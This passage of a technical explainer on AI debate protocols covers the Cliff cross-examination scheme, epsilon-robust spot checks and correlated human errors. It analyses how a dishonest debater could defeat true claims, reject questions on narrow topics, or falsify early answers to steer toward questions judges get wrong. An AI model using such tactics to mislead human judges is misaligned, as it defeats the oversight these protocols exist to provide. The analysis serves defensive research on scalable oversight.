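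The same power makes true claims harder to defend, because a dishonest B can use it to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on a fraction ε of questions. These errors add to any that people make themselves, so the argument may have to survive wrong answers on up to a fraction 2ε of questions.

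B can't write down its whole set of rejected questions, since that would require a decision on every possible question. Irving therefore uses a form of cross-examination with a third party called Cliff:

1. B sees the question under debate, and the protocol saves a copy of B in its current state. This copy is Cliff.
2. The protocol draws questions from μ and asks Cliff whether it would reject each one, to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
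3. A and B debate as usual. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject the question. If Cliff rejects it, B supplies the answer.

The protocol returns Cliff to its saved state after every question, so Cliff can't change its decisions as the debate goes on. A and B come after Cliff and can take its decisions into account. The check in step 2 needs no human answers, and about 3,000 questions would distinguish a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate about 98% of the time.

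Cliff has to decide in advance which questions to reject, and this could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves from a claim to its subclaims, but he doesn't know how. Different parts of an argument can lead to the same human question, so the protocol can't simply give each part its own share of the rejections. He is also unsure what the scheme can guarantee when the debaters have limited computing power, because B can then reject only sets of questions it can describe efficiently.

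### How often people are wrong, and on which questions

Irving also leaves μ unspecified. It could describe the questions people normally answer or the questions trained debaters put to them, and these can be very different. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters draw half of their questions from that 1%, people will be wrong in half of the debates.

B can't correct most of these mistakes if the 1% limit on rejections applies to the questions in debates. If the limit applies to ordinary questions instead, B can correct all the mistakes, but it can also defeat true claims on a narrow topic. For example, questions about caffeine trials make up far less than 1% of what people are normally asked to judge, so B could reject all of those questions and defeat any true claim about caffeine.

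A reader raised this objection in the comments, replacing human judgment with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The programs relevant to one debate are a tiny fraction of all programs, so B could reject every useful answer. The reader asked whether B chooses what to reject after seeing the question under debate, which it does in the version with Cliff. Saving Cliff before B sees the question would make it harder for B to target the useful answers, but Cliff would then have to anticipate human mistakes on every topic.

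It is also hard to choose ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the comments is to compare ordinary answers with those of expert teams who have more time. This could reveal careless mistakes, but the teams may share the outdated rule. A second suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the system can guard against while remaining useful, which may be less than people actually make.

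UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks whether prover-estimator debate could also let B block questions that exploit human biases. In the current protocol, B can only state a probability, and it loses reward if the person at the end gives a wrong answer that A predicted.

### Computations that survive wrong answers

Some programs can tolerate a few large mistakes without any special rule. These include the *ε-robust* programs that Chen and colleagues spot-check with a single prover. On every input, an ε-robust program gives the same output even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. If a changed answer leads to new questions, the answers to those questions count as errors only if they are also wrong. For example, if people wrongly drop one trial but correctly answer the ten different questions the program asks as a result, the program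 has received only one wrong answer.

In the spot check, the prover commits to its list of questions and answers by sending the verifier a *hash*, a short code computed from the whole list. The prover then uses a method published by Kilian in 1992 to show that the program outputs yes with these answers, without the verifier having to read the list. Finally, the verifier asks the oracle 2/ε questions chosen at random from the list.

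If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, these checks miss all of them with probability below 1/e², or about 14%. For ε = 0.01, the verifier needs 200 oracle answers, whether the program makes ten thousand queries or ten billion. The theorem limits the total chance of accepting a false claim to one half, and repetition can reduce that chance.

Chen and colleagues also prove versions that, unlike this one, are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. In those versions, the number of oracle questions grows with the number of rounds in which questions depend on earlier answers, up to logarithmic factors.

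The theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct, but the same robustness can also allow for human mistakes. If a program tolerates wrong answers to a fraction ε of its questions, half of this allowance can cover human mistakes and the other half lies by the prover. The verifier then needs about 4/ε checks instead of 2/ε. This works only if people make few mistakes on *every* path the prover could take. Otherwise, the prover could falsify a few early answers to lead the program toward questions that people get wrong, and the random checks would confirm the wrong answers.

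Chen and colleagues also show that one oracle query is enough, even without robustness, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random check almost always exposes a false list of answers. This could work for a database, which can be extended to such a polynomial. It doesn't fit human judgment, because the random point usually wouldn't correspond to a question a person could answer.

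### Robustness compared with a small K

For definite answers, an ε-robust program has a K of at most about 1/ε. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability at most δ. Then the expected fraction of wrong answers in a run is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, this fraction exceeds ε with probability at most δ/ε, and otherwise the output stays the same.

A program with a small K can depend entirely on one answer, so the reverse isn't true. The table shows three programs where everyone gives the same definite answer to each question.

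| Program | K | Share of wrong answers it can always survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, but one decides the output | 1 | None |
| 1,000 polls of 173 people, and every poll must pass | At most 4 | About 0.05% |
| Majority vote over 999 papers, with two-thirds support | Below 4 | About 17% |

In the second program, a shared mistake about one contract clause can change all 173 answers in its poll and reverse the result. The third program does better because its conclusion doesn't depend on any one paper.

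Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust in this sense. Rephrasing questions or polling several people can help correct for independent errors, but avoiding systematic errors requires questions that people are unlikely to get wrong for the same reason.

### Mistakes shared across different questions

Even a robust program can fail if one misconception affects many of its questions. Suppose people misjudge 4% of trials on average. If these mistakes are unrelated, a review of 300 trials will contain about 12 of them, and a program that can tolerate 30 will almost always give the correct result. But suppose all the mistakes come from a false belief about one type of trial, and one review in 25 consists entirely of such trials while the others contain none. The average error is still 4%, but the program fails in that one review because people misjudge every trial in it.

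Errors can be correlated across questions even if the answers to each individual question are independent. UK AISI points out that human biases are highly correlated across time and between judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because of shared weights, data and training. The paper also predicts that, because training removes the mistakes human reviewers catch, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

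The same problem affects evidence. Suppose nine papers support a conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If all nine rely on the same survey, and the survey has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. With 99 papers, the majority would almost never be wrong if the errors were independent, but it would still be wrong 10% of the time if every paper relied on that survey.

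*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note from 2026, makes this argument about the June 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. The note is right that adding evidence doesn't reduce a shared error, but wrong to treat the case where all the evidence fails together as the worst one. Suppose 19.8% of the time a random 50 of the 99 papers are wrong, and the rest of the time none are. Each paper is still wrong 10% of the time, because 0.198 × 50/99 = 0.1, but the majority is wrong almost twice as often as with the shared survey.

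The note also estimates that a set of papers whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 is equivalent to at most 100 independent papers, however large the set. This is correct for the variance of the share of wrong papers, but it can make a majority vote look much safer than it is. If each paper has a 10% chance of error, a majority of 100 independent papers would practically never be wrong. With a correlation of 0.01, a majority can be wrong about once in 180 cases, no matter how many papers there are.

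Correlated evidence mainly hurts an honest A whose evidence B can plausibly doubt all at once, because the soundness proof of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't rely on stability. The note instead presents correlated evidence as an opportunity for a dishonest A.

Checking a single paper against its original data can also expose the faulty survey, since every paper that relies on it is wrong. But this works only if the checker doesn't also trust the survey. If they do, B loses reward for doubting the paper, just as A lost reward in the 2023 protocol for correctly claiming that the trial was sound.

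UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open problem and asks whether debate could help settle it. For instance, B could trace all nine papers back to the same survey, which a person can confirm by checking their references. A shared assumption that no paper states would be much harder to find, especially if the judges hold it themselves.
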